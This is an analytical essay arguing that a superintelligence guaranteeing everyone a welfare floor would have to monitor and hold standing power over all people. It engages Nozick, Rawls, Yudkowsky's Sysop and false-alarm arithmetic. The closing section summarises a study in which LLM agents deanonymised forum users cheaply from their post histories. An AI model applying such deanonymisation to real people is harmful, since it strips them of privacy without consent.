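# Privacy and liberty costs of enforcing a guaranteed welfare floor under superintelligence

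## What a guaranteed welfare floor is

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare, capability or resources that a society guarantees to everyone. Existing welfare states set such floors with pensions, shelters and income support, but they miss some people, including those who never apply and those who live where no official looks. A few writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined a society in which a machine far more capable than any government closes those gaps, and people otherwise live as they please. A liberal can want that outcome and still ask how much enforcing it would reduce privacy and liberty.

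The machine in question is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Will MacAskill defines in *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) as AI that far outperforms the best humans in every domain. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) add that such a system might set its own goals. For a welfare floor, its reach probably matters more than its intelligence, because it could attend to billions of people at once and act within minutes on what it found.

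The proposal combines freedom above a welfare floor with a guarantee, which is a commitment to restore anyone who falls below the floor, including people whom nobody reports. The guarantor, which enforces this commitment, is a superintelligent AI or an institution that uses one. The floor has philosophical roots in Harry Frankfurt's "doctrine of sufficiency", which *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) dates to 1987. The doctrine holds that everyone should have enough and that economic equality is not important in itself. The freedom is that of ordinary liberalism, in that nobody above the floor has to justify how they live.

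Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, sketched an early version of such a floor, the Sysop Scenario, in which a benevolent superintelligence becomes the underlying operating system of the Solar System. Everyone alive may either upload (move their mind onto a computer) and take a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. Property rights apply from then on, and nobody may create a new citizen without transferring enough matter, energy and computing power for that citizen to live on. The Sysop keeps a presence even among those who refuse the new technology, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", and steps in when someone tries to create and abuse another mind. People can do what they like with the matter they control, but someone who tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house gets something like a software error. Yudkowsky's floor is closer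 to protection from abuse than to a level of welfare. He offered the scenario as a guess about what a benevolent AI would choose, and allowed that the guess fails if no single entity can be trusted with power.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises scenarios by the physicist Max Tegmark that treat a guaranteed income and an AI enforcer separately. His egalitarian utopia has a guaranteed income and no property. His benevolent dictator is an AI that openly runs society under strict rules, to most people's satisfaction. His protector god is a nearly omniscient AI that intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Defenders of a hybrid that combines the income with the enforcer have to say whether people would control their lives or only feel that they do.

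Many people would settle for such a world. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said the common-sense view is that an extremely good future requires little more than ending poverty, suffering and ill health and letting people be free. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, describes a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. MacAskill rejects the view because he thinks the best futures are a narrow target that a comfortable society could miss without noticing. The liberal's objection instead concerns the welfare floor, particularly who keeps a hundred billion people above it and by what means.

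### What the floor measures

A guarantor cannot enforce a welfare floor without a measure of what counts as enough. The floor could be defined by how life feels to a person, what the person can do and be, what the person has, or which options are open to them. These are easy to confuse because, for now, they mostly rise and fall together. Forethought points out that money, education and health help people on nearly every theory of wellbeing, so a welfare office today need not choose between theories. Once technology can redesign minds, the same life can rate very differently under different theories. A future full of "happiness machines", beings in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, might be a triumph if only experience matters and a near-total loss otherwise.

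To enforce a floor of felt welfare, a guarantor has to know how each person's life feels to them. Bank records don't show this, so the evidence has to come from what people say, how they behave, or what their bodies and brains are doing. All of this evidence can mislead, since people hide unhappiness and a sedated prisoner may register as calm. A guarantor could also misuse this measure by altering a miserable person to lift them over the floor, without improving their circumstances.

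Capabilities are what a person can do and be, such as eating properly, moving about and taking part in public life. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea as an alternative to counting either feelings or goods. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but the one who is fasting could eat. The guarantor therefore needs to know about people's bodies, skills and surroundings, and also what would happen if they tried to do things they are not doing.

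A floor defined by resources looks much simpler. The guarantor needs a list of people and a ledger of what each one holds, but doesn't need to know about their moods, bodies or plans. The ledger's designer must still decide whether the floor counts what a person received or what the person has left. A record of payments is enough to check what someone received, but checking what they have left requires continuous monitoring of spending, debts, gifts and thefts.

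One way to decide which resources count is to use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's examples include health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth, so the category covers much more than money. *Viatopia* extends the idea to a whole society after superintelligence. It provisionally lists "societal primary goods", which are useful to a society whatever future its members are aiming for. These include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. MacAskill was asking what puts a civilisation on a good course. A floor for each individual is a separate commitment, because a society could have all of these societal goods while some of its members lacked everything on Rawls's list.

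Options are the courses of action that other people and the world leave open to a person, such as taking another job, moving to another town or walking out of a building. Capabilities also depend on the person's own powers, so someone too ill to travel may have the option to travel but not the capability. A guarantor of options has to know about anyone who could block them, including employers, relatives, landlords and guards.

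Money cannot always make up for a missing option. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on the economic theorem that ideal markets are efficient, treats a person's welfare as a function of private goods, rights that bear on autonomy, and the institutional background. A later 2026 paper with the same main title, on the companion theorem about redistribution, calls an autonomy right non-fungible when no change in commodities alone can replicate or compensate for what it adds to welfare. If the freedom to leave a household is such a right, no payment to the household will bring members who lack it up to the floor.

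Collecting any of these facts is monitoring if someone could infer a person's condition from them, whether or not a human ever looks.

### Aiming at a floor and guaranteeing one

Much of the writing on AI and welfare aims for a floor but does not guarantee one. O'Neill and colleagues want an economy whose goal is enough for all within environmental limits, and they want to replace optimisation with satisficing, which means seeking a good-enough result. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for AI that actively helps people flourish through "scaffolded autonomy", in which the person receiving help keeps the final choice. Neither goal commits anyone to finding the individuals who fall below the floor.

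Other arrangements would make a floor likely but not guaranteed. Futurism reported in 2026 on OpenAI's idea of a public wealth fund that would pay citizens from the returns on AI companies and on firms that adopt AI, and objected that growth can stall even with superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, expect democracies to redistribute if AI displaces human labour, since voters do not want to starve. That seems right, but it relies on incentives, and incentives leave exceptions. A system that keeps 99.9 per cent of eight billion people above the floor leaves eight million below it.

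Goldstein and Salib judge institutions by their expected value rather than by whether they reach a threshold. They criticise MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia, his term for a society on track for a near-best future. Under that definition, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the best feasible outcome, while a liberal order would reach 45 per cent for certain. The coup's expected value is only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option a viatopian should prefer. Their example concerns civilisation as a whole, but it applies to individuals at least in that a guarantor who cares only about getting people over a threshold may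 give up too much to do it.

A good overall score cannot serve as a floor either. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes a single welfare metric for AI governance and multiplies its components, so a total loss of human agency would reduce the score to zero. Under business-as-usual settings, the penalty becomes substantial only once the loss of agency is severe, and the paper recommends enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. But even that minimum is set for a whole economy, while a guaranteed floor has to hold for each person.

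None of these works writes such a guarantee as a formula, but it is easy enough to write one. Let W_i(t) be the condition of person i at time t, in whichever measure the guarantor uses. Let F be the floor and d the longest delay the guarantee allows. Then:

A guaranteed welfare floor ensures that whenever anyone's welfare is below a level F, it rises to at least F within a time d.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "every". A sample survey would miss people, and a helpline would miss those who never ask for help. The allowed delay, d, matters almost as much. Someone without a bed can perhaps wait a day, but a choking child cannot wait ten minutes. No delay is short enough to help someone who has already died, so a guarantor that promises to keep people alive must act on forecasts, before W_i falls. The formula also has no term for what the person did, deserves or wants. The guarantee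 never expires, so someone who recovers and then falls below the floor again must be helped again within d.

Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* imagines an AI that tries to ensure a person makes at least $1,000,000. The AI predicts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. She appears to have earned nearly all of the money herself, but her work made no difference to how much she ended up with, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing. If the AI had instead given her a flat $1,000,000, she would have ended up with $1,999,750, and every dollar she earned would have added to her total. One of the essay's two imagined speakers says that the AI that gives the flat million "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less". The flat gift resembles unconditional provision, which gives everyone the same resources without checking need,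 conduct or result. The top-up works like a guarantee, and the AI could calculate the $250 only by knowing her mind and circumstances well enough to predict her income.

### The hermit, the captive and the spender

Three invented people show how much depends on the choice of measure.

A hermit lives alone in a cold hut with little food, and is content. He is far below the floor if it is measured in resources, but above it if measured in felt welfare. Whether he is below a floor measured in capabilities or options depends on whether he could go down to the village and live differently if he wished, which nobody can tell by looking at the hut. A guarantor that wrongly judges him to be below the floor raises a false alarm and sends help he has no use for.

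A captive held in a house by other people cannot call for help, and her captors answer for her when anyone asks, so a guarantor that waits for complaints will never receive one from her. Money may still reach an account in her name, so she can count as well provided for if the floor is measured by resources, even though she is about as far below it as a person can be if it is measured by the options open to her.

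A person might receive ample resources and then lose them, for example to gambling or fraud. If the floor is defined by what he receives, the guarantor has already met its obligation. If it is defined by what he has left, the guarantor must either replace the resources after each loss or prevent losses by controlling how he uses them. Under Yudkowsky's Sysop, which divides the Solar System once and tracks property afterwards, the loss would presumably stand.

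The liberal objection to the hybrid proposal has no single author and draws on political philosophy, welfare policy and writing about AI. Its basic idea appears in a reader's comment on *Freedom Is All We Need*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. The comment suggests that an AI with "perfect surveillance" could let people do whatever they want, because it could always prevent a tragedy at the last moment. The commenter's reservation was that this would take a lot of resources, but a liberal would object first to the surveillance. The guarantor cannot know in advance who has fallen below the floor, so to keep its promise to the captive it has to monitor everyone, including the hermit. It also has to hold a standing power to intervene in any life, so any freedom people have above the floor is under observation and depends on the guarantor's permission.

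## The argument that a guarantee requires monitoring and intervention

The liberal objection can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

1. A guarantee covers people whose condition nobody reports.
2. To restore someone to the floor, the guarantor must learn that the person is below it.
3. Anyone may fall below the floor, so the guarantor must be able to learn this about everyone.
4. The guarantor must be able to overcome whatever keeps a person below the floor, including other people and sometimes the person's own choice.
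5. Standing knowledge of people's lives and standing power over them are costs even when the guarantor does not use them.

The conclusion is that a guaranteed floor costs everyone some privacy and some liberty, including people who never come near it.

A guarantee covers unreported cases by definition. It is not obvious that the guarantor must find out who has fallen below the floor, because a town can put a drinking fountain on every street without learning who is thirsty. The claim that anyone may fall seems right, since a rich and healthy person can have a stroke or marry someone violent. If so, watching only the poor, the sick and the isolated would not be enough. A superintelligence might predict who is at risk and ignore everyone else, but it would need information about everyone to make the prediction.

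The claim about power is that a guarantor must be able to defeat anyone who holds a person below the floor, and to override a person's own choice to live below it. The first part follows because a guarantor that cannot defeat a captive's captors cannot keep its promise to her. Whether the second part follows depends on how the guarantor measures the floor. If it measures the resources a person has, it would have to raise a contented hermit to the floor even if he objected. A liberal who drops the second part can still make the argument, because a guarantor with enough power to defeat any captor can defeat anyone.

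Only the last premise is about value. Someone could accept the other four, agree that the guarantor will know and be able to do a great deal, and see no harm in that until the guarantor does something wrong.

### Whether the conclusion follows

A guarantee requires monitoring even if the guarantor investigates only when something prompts it, the way a fire brigade can enter any house in a city but waits for an alarm. Under a guarantee, the prompt cannot depend on anyone's decision to report, so it has to come from a sensor, a regular check or the absence of an expected sign. These have to cover every person at least as often as the permitted delay requires.

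The monitoring could be very limited. If the floor guaranteed only survival, a wristband that transmitted the wearer's pulse would be enough to detect a failure, and it would reveal little about their friends or politics. The premises therefore imply that the guarantor monitors everyone, but they would imply total surveillance only if the floor were more demanding.

The premises also do not mention a single guarantor. Neighbours could check on one another and keep what they learned among themselves. This arrangement fails if the neighbours are holding someone captive. Someone from outside must then be able to find out and get in, and if the outsiders are complicit, someone else must be able to get past them. Eventually, either there is a guarantor that nobody can shut out or there are places that the guarantee does not reach.

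Even if we grant all five premises, it follows only that guaranteeing the floor takes away some privacy or liberty, not that a society should reject the floor. The captive loses liberty too, and much more of it than the hermit loses when a machine checks that he is alive.

Each of four replies to the objection denies a different premise:

- People who favour privacy-preserving monitoring accept that the guarantor must be able to detect a fall in anyone's life. They deny that this knowledge has to be a cost, because structured transparency, meaning design that lets information serve one approved use and no other, could prevent its misuse. The standing power to intervene remains.
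- Supporters of unconditional provision deny that the guarantor must learn who is below the floor. If everyone receives the same resources, nobody has to look for the people who need them.
- An opt-in guarantee removes the need to be able to learn about everyone, because the guarantor monitors only people who have agreed to it.
- Under an exit guarantee, the guarantor does not have to overcome everything that keeps a person down. It keeps a way out open and leaves the rest to the person.

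None of these replies openly denies that a guarantee covers unreported cases, because that would mean giving up the guarantee. Some of them may still give it up implicitly. Payments don't help a captive if her captors take them, nor does an opt-in arrangement if she never had the chance to opt in.

### Nozick on patterns and interference

The best-known precursor of the claim about intervention is a basketball example in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick defended a minimal state that protects people against murder, assault, theft and fraud and does not redistribute wealth. He held that people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it justly or received it from someone who was entitled to it, so whether a distribution is just depends on its history.

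Nozick contrasted this with two other kinds of principle. A patterned principle makes shares vary with some feature of people, such as merit, need or effort. Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution depends only on the structure of who has what, such as how equal it is. He extended the word "pattern" to cover both.

Nozick has the reader choose a favourite distribution, D1, and suppose that everyone has exactly what it assigns. Wilt Chamberlain, a star basketball player, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come during the season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The result is a new distribution, D2. Everyone was entitled to their money under D1, everyone who paid chose to pay, and people who stayed at home still have their full shares. Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust.

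To restore D1, a state would have to stop people from making such transfers or keep taking the proceeds. Nozick concludes that no pattern can last without "continuous interference with people's lives". He makes the same point with a small factory in a socialist society. Someone melts down a few possessions to build a machine and offers philosophy lectures to anyone who will crank it. To prevent private industry from arising this way, the society would have to "forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults".

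The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads this argument as a charge of inconsistency. People who favour a pattern hand out shares in the name of justice, then treat the harmless use of those shares as a source of injustice. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's remark that such theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". Readers often take the argument instead as an appeal to liberty against equality, which would beg the question against anyone who ranks equality higher.

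Nozick wrote about interference and said little about surveillance. He came closest when he considered whether people might voluntarily maintain a distributive pattern. He objected that each person would need enough information about their own actions and everyone else's to know which actions would upset the pattern. An enforcer would need the same information. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that nobody could know enough about each person's situation to reward people according to moral merit. Nozick asked whether justice would demand that we do so if we did have the knowledge. The question was hypothetical for a human government, but a superintelligent guarantor might have that knowledge, and people would then lose the protection of Hayek's practical obstacle.

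### Whether a floor is a pattern

A guaranteed floor is a pattern by Nozick's definitions, since it depends on what people have now, regardless of how they came to have it. But it is a weak pattern, and Nozick conceded that "some very weak patterns" might survive free exchange. His Wilt Chamberlain example poses no threat to a floor. Each fan pays Chamberlain 25 cents, so a fan falls below the floor only if he was within 25 cents of it beforehand, and a floor doesn't limit how rich Chamberlain becomes.

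*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* (Vallentyne 2011) argues that a principle giving everyone enough annual income for basic subsistence will not require frequent significant adjustments if people start with just shares and there is moderate abundance. That seems right for any one person, who might go a lifetime without needing help. But if one in ten thousand of the world's eight billion people fell below the floor each year, a guarantor would have to act about 2,200 times a day.

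People can still upset a floor by choice. The gambler loses his money as freely as the fans pay Chamberlain, and the guarantor then faces Nozick's dilemma on a smaller scale, having to choose between replacing the money and controlling how he uses it. Nozick guessed that every pattern is either unstable or one that his own system of free exchange would satisfy anyway. A floor looks unstable if it is measured by what people have left, and safer if it is measured by what they once received, because nothing they do later can change what they received.

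Nozick's objection therefore applies only partly to a guaranteed floor. The guarantor would rarely have to interfere with most people by taking from them or stopping them from trading, but it would have to keep checking whether they had fallen below the floor.

Vallentyne also doubts that Nozick's own system avoids constant interference, since enforcing property rights means threatening, stopping and punishing people who use what belongs to others. He adds that people's holdings might be conditional from the start. In his example, nobody has an unconditional right to more than 150 per cent of the average person's wealth, and anything above that belongs to the king. Fans who freely give Chamberlain their quarters can't give him an unconditional right they never had, so the king takes only what is already his when he collects the excess. A society could similarly make all property rights conditional,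 so that holdings are available when someone falls below the floor.

Nozick himself attached such a condition to private property. Following John Locke, he held that people may take unowned things as private property only if this leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. The condition still applies after the property changes hands. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing to cause the drought. This is a floor of sorts for each person, but a low one, because it compares people with how they would have fared if nobody had owned the resources. It also gives anyone left worse off a complaint against the owners, but Nozick doesn't require anyone to look for people who haven't complained.

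### Taxes announced in advance

John Rawls replied to Nozick that redistribution need not come as a surprise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls's principles govern a society's basic rules, not who holds what from day to day. Those rules include taxes that everyone can foresee. Chamberlain signs his contract knowing the tax rate, so if the government takes 70 per cent of his $250,000, he loses nothing he was entitled to keep.

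The reply is that the rules have to keep changing. Rawls wanted institutions that make the worst-off group as well off as possible over their lifetimes. Tastes, technology and opportunities change unpredictably, so the best set of taxes changes with them, and Rawls admitted that adjustments would always be necessary. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers, 2017) defends a version of this reply by the philosopher Eric Mack. Mack argued that people who live under a pattern can never know what is truly theirs. If they save while their neighbours spend everything, the pattern may require some of their savings to go to the neighbours. Gordon Barnes, whom the paper answers, replied that libertarians cannot tell people what they will have in future either, because they can promise only what others freely choose to pay.

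Barnes is right that no theory can promise anyone a sum of money, but Mack's worry is about losing what one already has, and a market does not take savings away to improve a pattern of distribution. This worry has less force against a floor than against Rawls's own principle, so Rawls's defence works better for a floor. A government that must do as well as possible for the worst off has a reason to revise taxes whenever someone finds a better scheme. If it must only maintain a fixed floor, it has a reason to do so only when the money runs short, which might be rare in a very rich society.

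Advance notice does much less to answer the objection about monitoring. When a tax rate is published, people know what they will owe and can plan around it. A published law under which a machine checks every household each night for captives would be just as predictable, but a liberal would still have the same reasons to dislike it. The guarantor also cannot announce in advance who will need help, so it has to find that out as it happens.

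Nozick's argument also doesn't count against freeing the captive. Holding her violates rights that his minimal state exists to protect, and on his theory she may authorise others to use force on her behalf. His argument against patterns applies to the gambler's losses and to whoever pays for them. The liberal's difficulty with the captive is how to find her, and another precursor of the objection begins with hidden victims like her.

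### The Sysop and the hell polis

Yudkowsky arrived at the Sysop, his single operating system for the Solar System, by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998). In the novel, most of humanity has moved onto computers and lives in "polises", devices perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are independent and at peace with one another. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asks why they would be, and argues that such a world fails whether or not a polis can defend itself.

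Suppose first that attack is stronger than defence. Each new superintelligence founds a polis with its own idea of how to treat people. Most are good, but eventually one is an aggressor and destroys everyone whom an existing superintelligence isn't shielding. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. He gives no numbers, but if each new polis independently had a one in a thousand chance of being evil, the chance of at least one evil polis among five thousand would be about 99 per cent.

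Yudkowsky thinks it would be worse if defence were stronger and every polis were safe from attack. A ruling class could then set up a polis without rules against coercion and create and torture "countless trillions" of minds inside it, and nobody outside could break in to stop them. He calls this the "hell polis" problem. His solution is to put the Sysop underneath every polis, where it could stop the abuse. Communities might still run their own virtual operating systems on top of it.

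A hell polis holds captives on an enormous scale. They cannot report their treatment, outsiders cannot see in, and their rulers will resist any rescue. Once private computers can hold victims too, a guarantor that protects every mind needs some access to every private computer. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping the Sysop present on Earth is to ensure that nobody "creates a tormentable AI on their home computer".

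Under a less intrusive design, the guarantor might inspect each polis once, before it seals itself, and then leave it alone. That would be enough for that polis if the guarantor could prove that its software would never permit torture and that nobody inside could rewrite it. But these inspections would miss any computer built in secret, so the guarantor would still have to know where all the computers were.

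Yudkowsky doesn't think any of this must be oppressive, and says in a footnote that omnipotence does not imply "meddlesomeness, or intrusiveness". This is a fair answer to the worry that the Sysop would pester people, but it doesn't address surveillance. To block the laser aimed at a neighbour's house and leave all other lasers alone, the Sysop has to follow what people are doing with the matter they control.

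He responds to fears about the Sysop's power by arguing that people fear power because they have lived among humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it. He sees no good reason to expect the same tendency in minds in general, though he says his verdict depends on being right about this. A liberal might doubt that he is right, and one who thinks freedom requires that nobody hold unchecked power over others would object even to an incorruptible Sysop.

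Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a means to an end. If someone showed that a Sysop wouldn't help, or that neither of his two problems existed, he would lose his reason for wanting one. He lists claims that would favour many independent civilisations if they were true. One is that the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops would outweigh the suffering of the victims in hell polises. Almost no amount of annoyance could outweigh the torture of trillions, but this comparison counts the Sysop's standing knowledge and power as a harm only to the extent that people mind them. Somebody who never learned that the Sysop was there would feel no frustration, yet the last premise of the liberal objection is that this person has lost something too.

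### Every right needs enforcement

*The Cost of Rights* (Holmes and Sunstein, 1999) is not about AI, but it offers the best general reply to the objection. It argues that all legally enforceable rights cost money, and so challenges the common distinction between negative rights, which require the government to leave people alone, and positive rights, which require it to provide something. It points out that a right not to be robbed is worth little unless the government provides police, prosecutors, courts and prisons.

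*Rights, Costs, and the Incommensurability Problem*, Barnett's (2000) review of *The Cost of Rights*, reports that the United States spent $73 billion on police and corrections in 1992, and $11.6 billion in 1996 on disaster relief and insurance that protected private property. Barnett describes enforcement as detecting and punishing people who violate rights and running a legal system in which victims can seek compensation. *The Cost of Rights* names Nozick among the libertarians who speak fondly of a "minimal" state, and objects that a state able to suppress force and fraud is neither small nor easy to maintain.

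The reply is stronger if we replace "below the floor" with "a victim of assault" in the five premises. Some assaults go unreported. The police must learn of an assault to help the victim, and anyone may become a victim. The police also need enough force to overcome the attacker, and they hold that force in reserve all the time. If the argument defeats the case for a guaranteed floor, it seems to defeat the case for the police too, which hardly any liberal wants. The liberal must either reject a premise or admit that standing knowledge and power are sometimes justified despite the loss of privacy and liberty.

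One could object that some rights are negative, but even when a government can respect a right by doing nothing, it must act to guarantee that none of its officers will violate it. Times Higher Education's *Counting the cost of feeling free*, another review of the book, observes that a right not to be tortured by agents of the state is a right "to have them do nothing". But the reviewer adds that people are likely to care about whether the police have the training not to torture and whether someone will stop them if they try.

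The more important difference is between enforcing a right and guaranteeing the outcome that the right protects. Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010) uses "positive right" in an unusual sense, to describe how people behave. In this sense, a person has a positive right not to be killed if the consequences for a killer are such that others "probably won't" kill that person. The word "probably" fits ordinary policing, which works largely by deterrence and so does not require catching everyone. Suppose a burglar would gain g from a break-in, faces a penalty that he values at S, and has a probability p of being caught. If he cares only about the expected result, he stays at home when pS is greater than g. With a penalty ten times the gain, the police need to catch only slightly more than one burglar in ten.

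The threat of punishment cannot guarantee a welfare floor. It does not prevent strokes or failed harvests, and punishing a captor years later does not bring the captive back above the floor within the time the guarantee allows. The guarantor therefore has to find everyone who falls below the floor in time to help them.

Police also learn about most of what they investigate because somebody tells them. A complaint gives them a reason to investigate one person and leave others alone. If nobody complains, they may never look, and the law generally allows this. It even allows some failures to act on what officials already know. Barnett cites *DeShaney v. Winnebago County*, a 1989 case in which social workers had ignored glaring signs that a parent was abusing a child, who was left severely disabled. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to due process does not oblige the government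 to ensure even minimal safety for private citizens, so the child had no constitutional guarantee that anyone would protect his right not to be beaten.

So a guarantee removes two limits on ordinary enforcement, because its enforcer can't wait for a complaint or accept that some cases will be missed. That is enough to answer the charge that the liberal objection would abolish the police, but it doesn't show that those limits are worth keeping. Holmes and Sunstein would have courts and legislators ask how much of a right people want, what the cheapest way to protect it is, who gains and loses, and how protecting it affects other rights. On their account, enforcement is incomplete largely because budgets are finite. A superintelligence could make observation so cheap that money no longer limited it, and could then use the same system to find every hungry person and every assault.

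A liberal who objects to the first use therefore has to object to the second, and say that incomplete policing was partly a good thing. This is uncomfortable because it means accepting that some assailants will escape whom the state could have caught. But liberals already accept this when they require the police to have grounds for suspicion before searching a house, and they don't do so to save money. In Barnett's summary, Holmes and Sunstein count the costs of enforcing rights, complying with them and shifting resources between groups. The privacy that people lose when the state looks for violations doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

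Most of the loss of privacy would come from finding the last few cases. Suppose that complaints, witnesses and ordinary inquiries brought 95 of every 100 people below the floor to the guarantor's attention. The other five could be in any house, so the guarantor would have to be able to see into every house to find them. A society that accepted missing those five could avoid nearly all of the additional monitoring. But many of the people it missed would be those whom someone else was preventing from asking for help, and they have the strongest reason to want a guarantee.

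## How much a guarantor must observe

A guarantor has to find the few people below the floor among the billions above it, so even a test that is almost always right will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or 1 in 10,000, are below the floor. The guarantor checks everyone with a test that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. The test finds 792,000 people and misses 8,000. It also raises about 8 million false alarms, so only 9 per cent of alarms are real. For 90 per cent of alarms to be real, the test could raise only 88,000 false ones, or about 1 for every 90,000 people above the floor.

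We can see how accurate the test must be by redoing the calculation in odds. Before the check, the odds that a person is below the floor are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the test's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it flags someone below the floor than someone above it. The illustrative test has a ratio of 990 (99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent), so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 10. To raise them to 9 to 1, the test would need a ratio of about 90,000.

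Researchers who try to predict suicide face a similar problem with much weaker tests. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, found likelihood ratios between 6 and 10. About 1 person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year, so at best one alarm in a thousand would be right. Among patients who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16 per cent harm themselves again within a year, so more than half of the alarms would be right. A health service can concentrate on such patients. A guarantor can also watch high-risk groups more closely, but it still has to find people whom nothing had marked out as being at risk.

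The guarantor could also follow up each alarm with a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would clear all but about 8,000 of the 8 million people wrongly flagged, and 99 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. The number of people missed would roughly double, to 16,000. But the guarantor would have looked more closely at the lives of 8 million people with nothing wrong. Two tests also often make the same mistake. If the floor is a level of felt welfare, any test that infers unhappiness from cold, hunger and solitude will wrongly flag a contented hermit, however many times the guarantor repeats it.

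### Delay

If the guarantor checks everyone every T days and people fall below the floor at random moments, someone who stays below it waits T/2 days on average for the next check. If an episode lasts L days, where L is less than T, the guarantor detects it with probability L/T. A guarantor that checks monthly therefore detects only one in ten three-day episodes.

More frequent checks find people sooner but give the test more chances to be wrong. These figures use the same illustrative test and ignore the 1 per cent of cases that it misses:

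| Time between checks | Average wait | Three-day episodes found | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 10% | 97 million |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 43% | 417 million |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100% | 2.9 billion |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% | 420 billion |

With checks every ten minutes, the average person would set off a false alarm about once a week. If the test misjudged the same people every time, the yearly total would be the same, but all the alarms would fall on the same 8 million people. They would have to explain themselves constantly, while most other people would never notice the system.

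A guarantee depends on the longest wait, T, not the average. If the guarantor promises help within a day, it has to check more than once a day to leave time for help to arrive. To help a choking child in time, it would have to watch almost continuously.

A fixed timetable also lets captors prepare for each check by making the house look normal for an hour. If the guarantor instead checked at random moments, averaging once a month, captors would not know when to prepare. But the average wait would double to a month, and some people would wait much longer, so the guarantor could no longer promise to find anyone by a deadline.

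A guarantor has to forecast some harms, and a forecast over a short period is harder to get right. *Suicide risk assessment* explains that a patient who will die by suicide in three months is still alive after a week, so a warning that covers only that week counts as a false alarm. In its modelled example of patients leaving psychiatric care, there are about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, and at least 4,600 over a single day. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* found the same pattern in real records. Among the 5 per cent of cases its model rated as highest risk, 1.6 per cent of the warnings were right over 180 days and 0.19 per cent over 7 days, although these cases included a similar share of all the deaths in both periods.

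### What superintelligence changes

A superintelligence would be better than any existing model at interpreting signals, but a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how much this can help. Let X be a person's condition, Y the signals that the guarantor receives, and Z whatever it computes from those signals. Then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No analysis can extract more about a person's condition than the signals contain. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, proves this by adding up in two ways what Y and Z together reveal about X. The total is I(X;Y), because Z adds nothing once Y is known. It is also I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least I(X;Z).

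If the guarantor sees only bank balances, and a captive's balance looks just like her contented neighbour's, no amount of intelligence will let it tell the two women apart. It needs another signal, such as the captive's voice or her captors' grocery bills.

The theorem describes an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, and real observers usually fall well short of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text contain the same information in the theorem's sense, but a human reader can use it only after decryption. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues likewise argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that how much structure an observer can extract from data depends on its computing power. A superintelligence could therefore learn things from existing records that nobody can learn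 now. It might still fail against good encryption. Cryptographers conjecture that, without the key, no method can distinguish some encrypted data from random data in a practical amount of computing time.

A system that reasons better can identify many more people from the same data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used large language models (LLMs) to match anonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. They set the system to abstain when it was unsure, so that 99 per cent of the matches it did make would be right. It matched 4.4 per cent of the accounts when it only picked the most similar profile, and 45.1 per cent when a model also reasoned about the most likely candidates.

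In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents a summary of each user's posts, without names or links, and let them search the web. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 people, and 90 per cent of the names they gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues but might have needed hours for each person.

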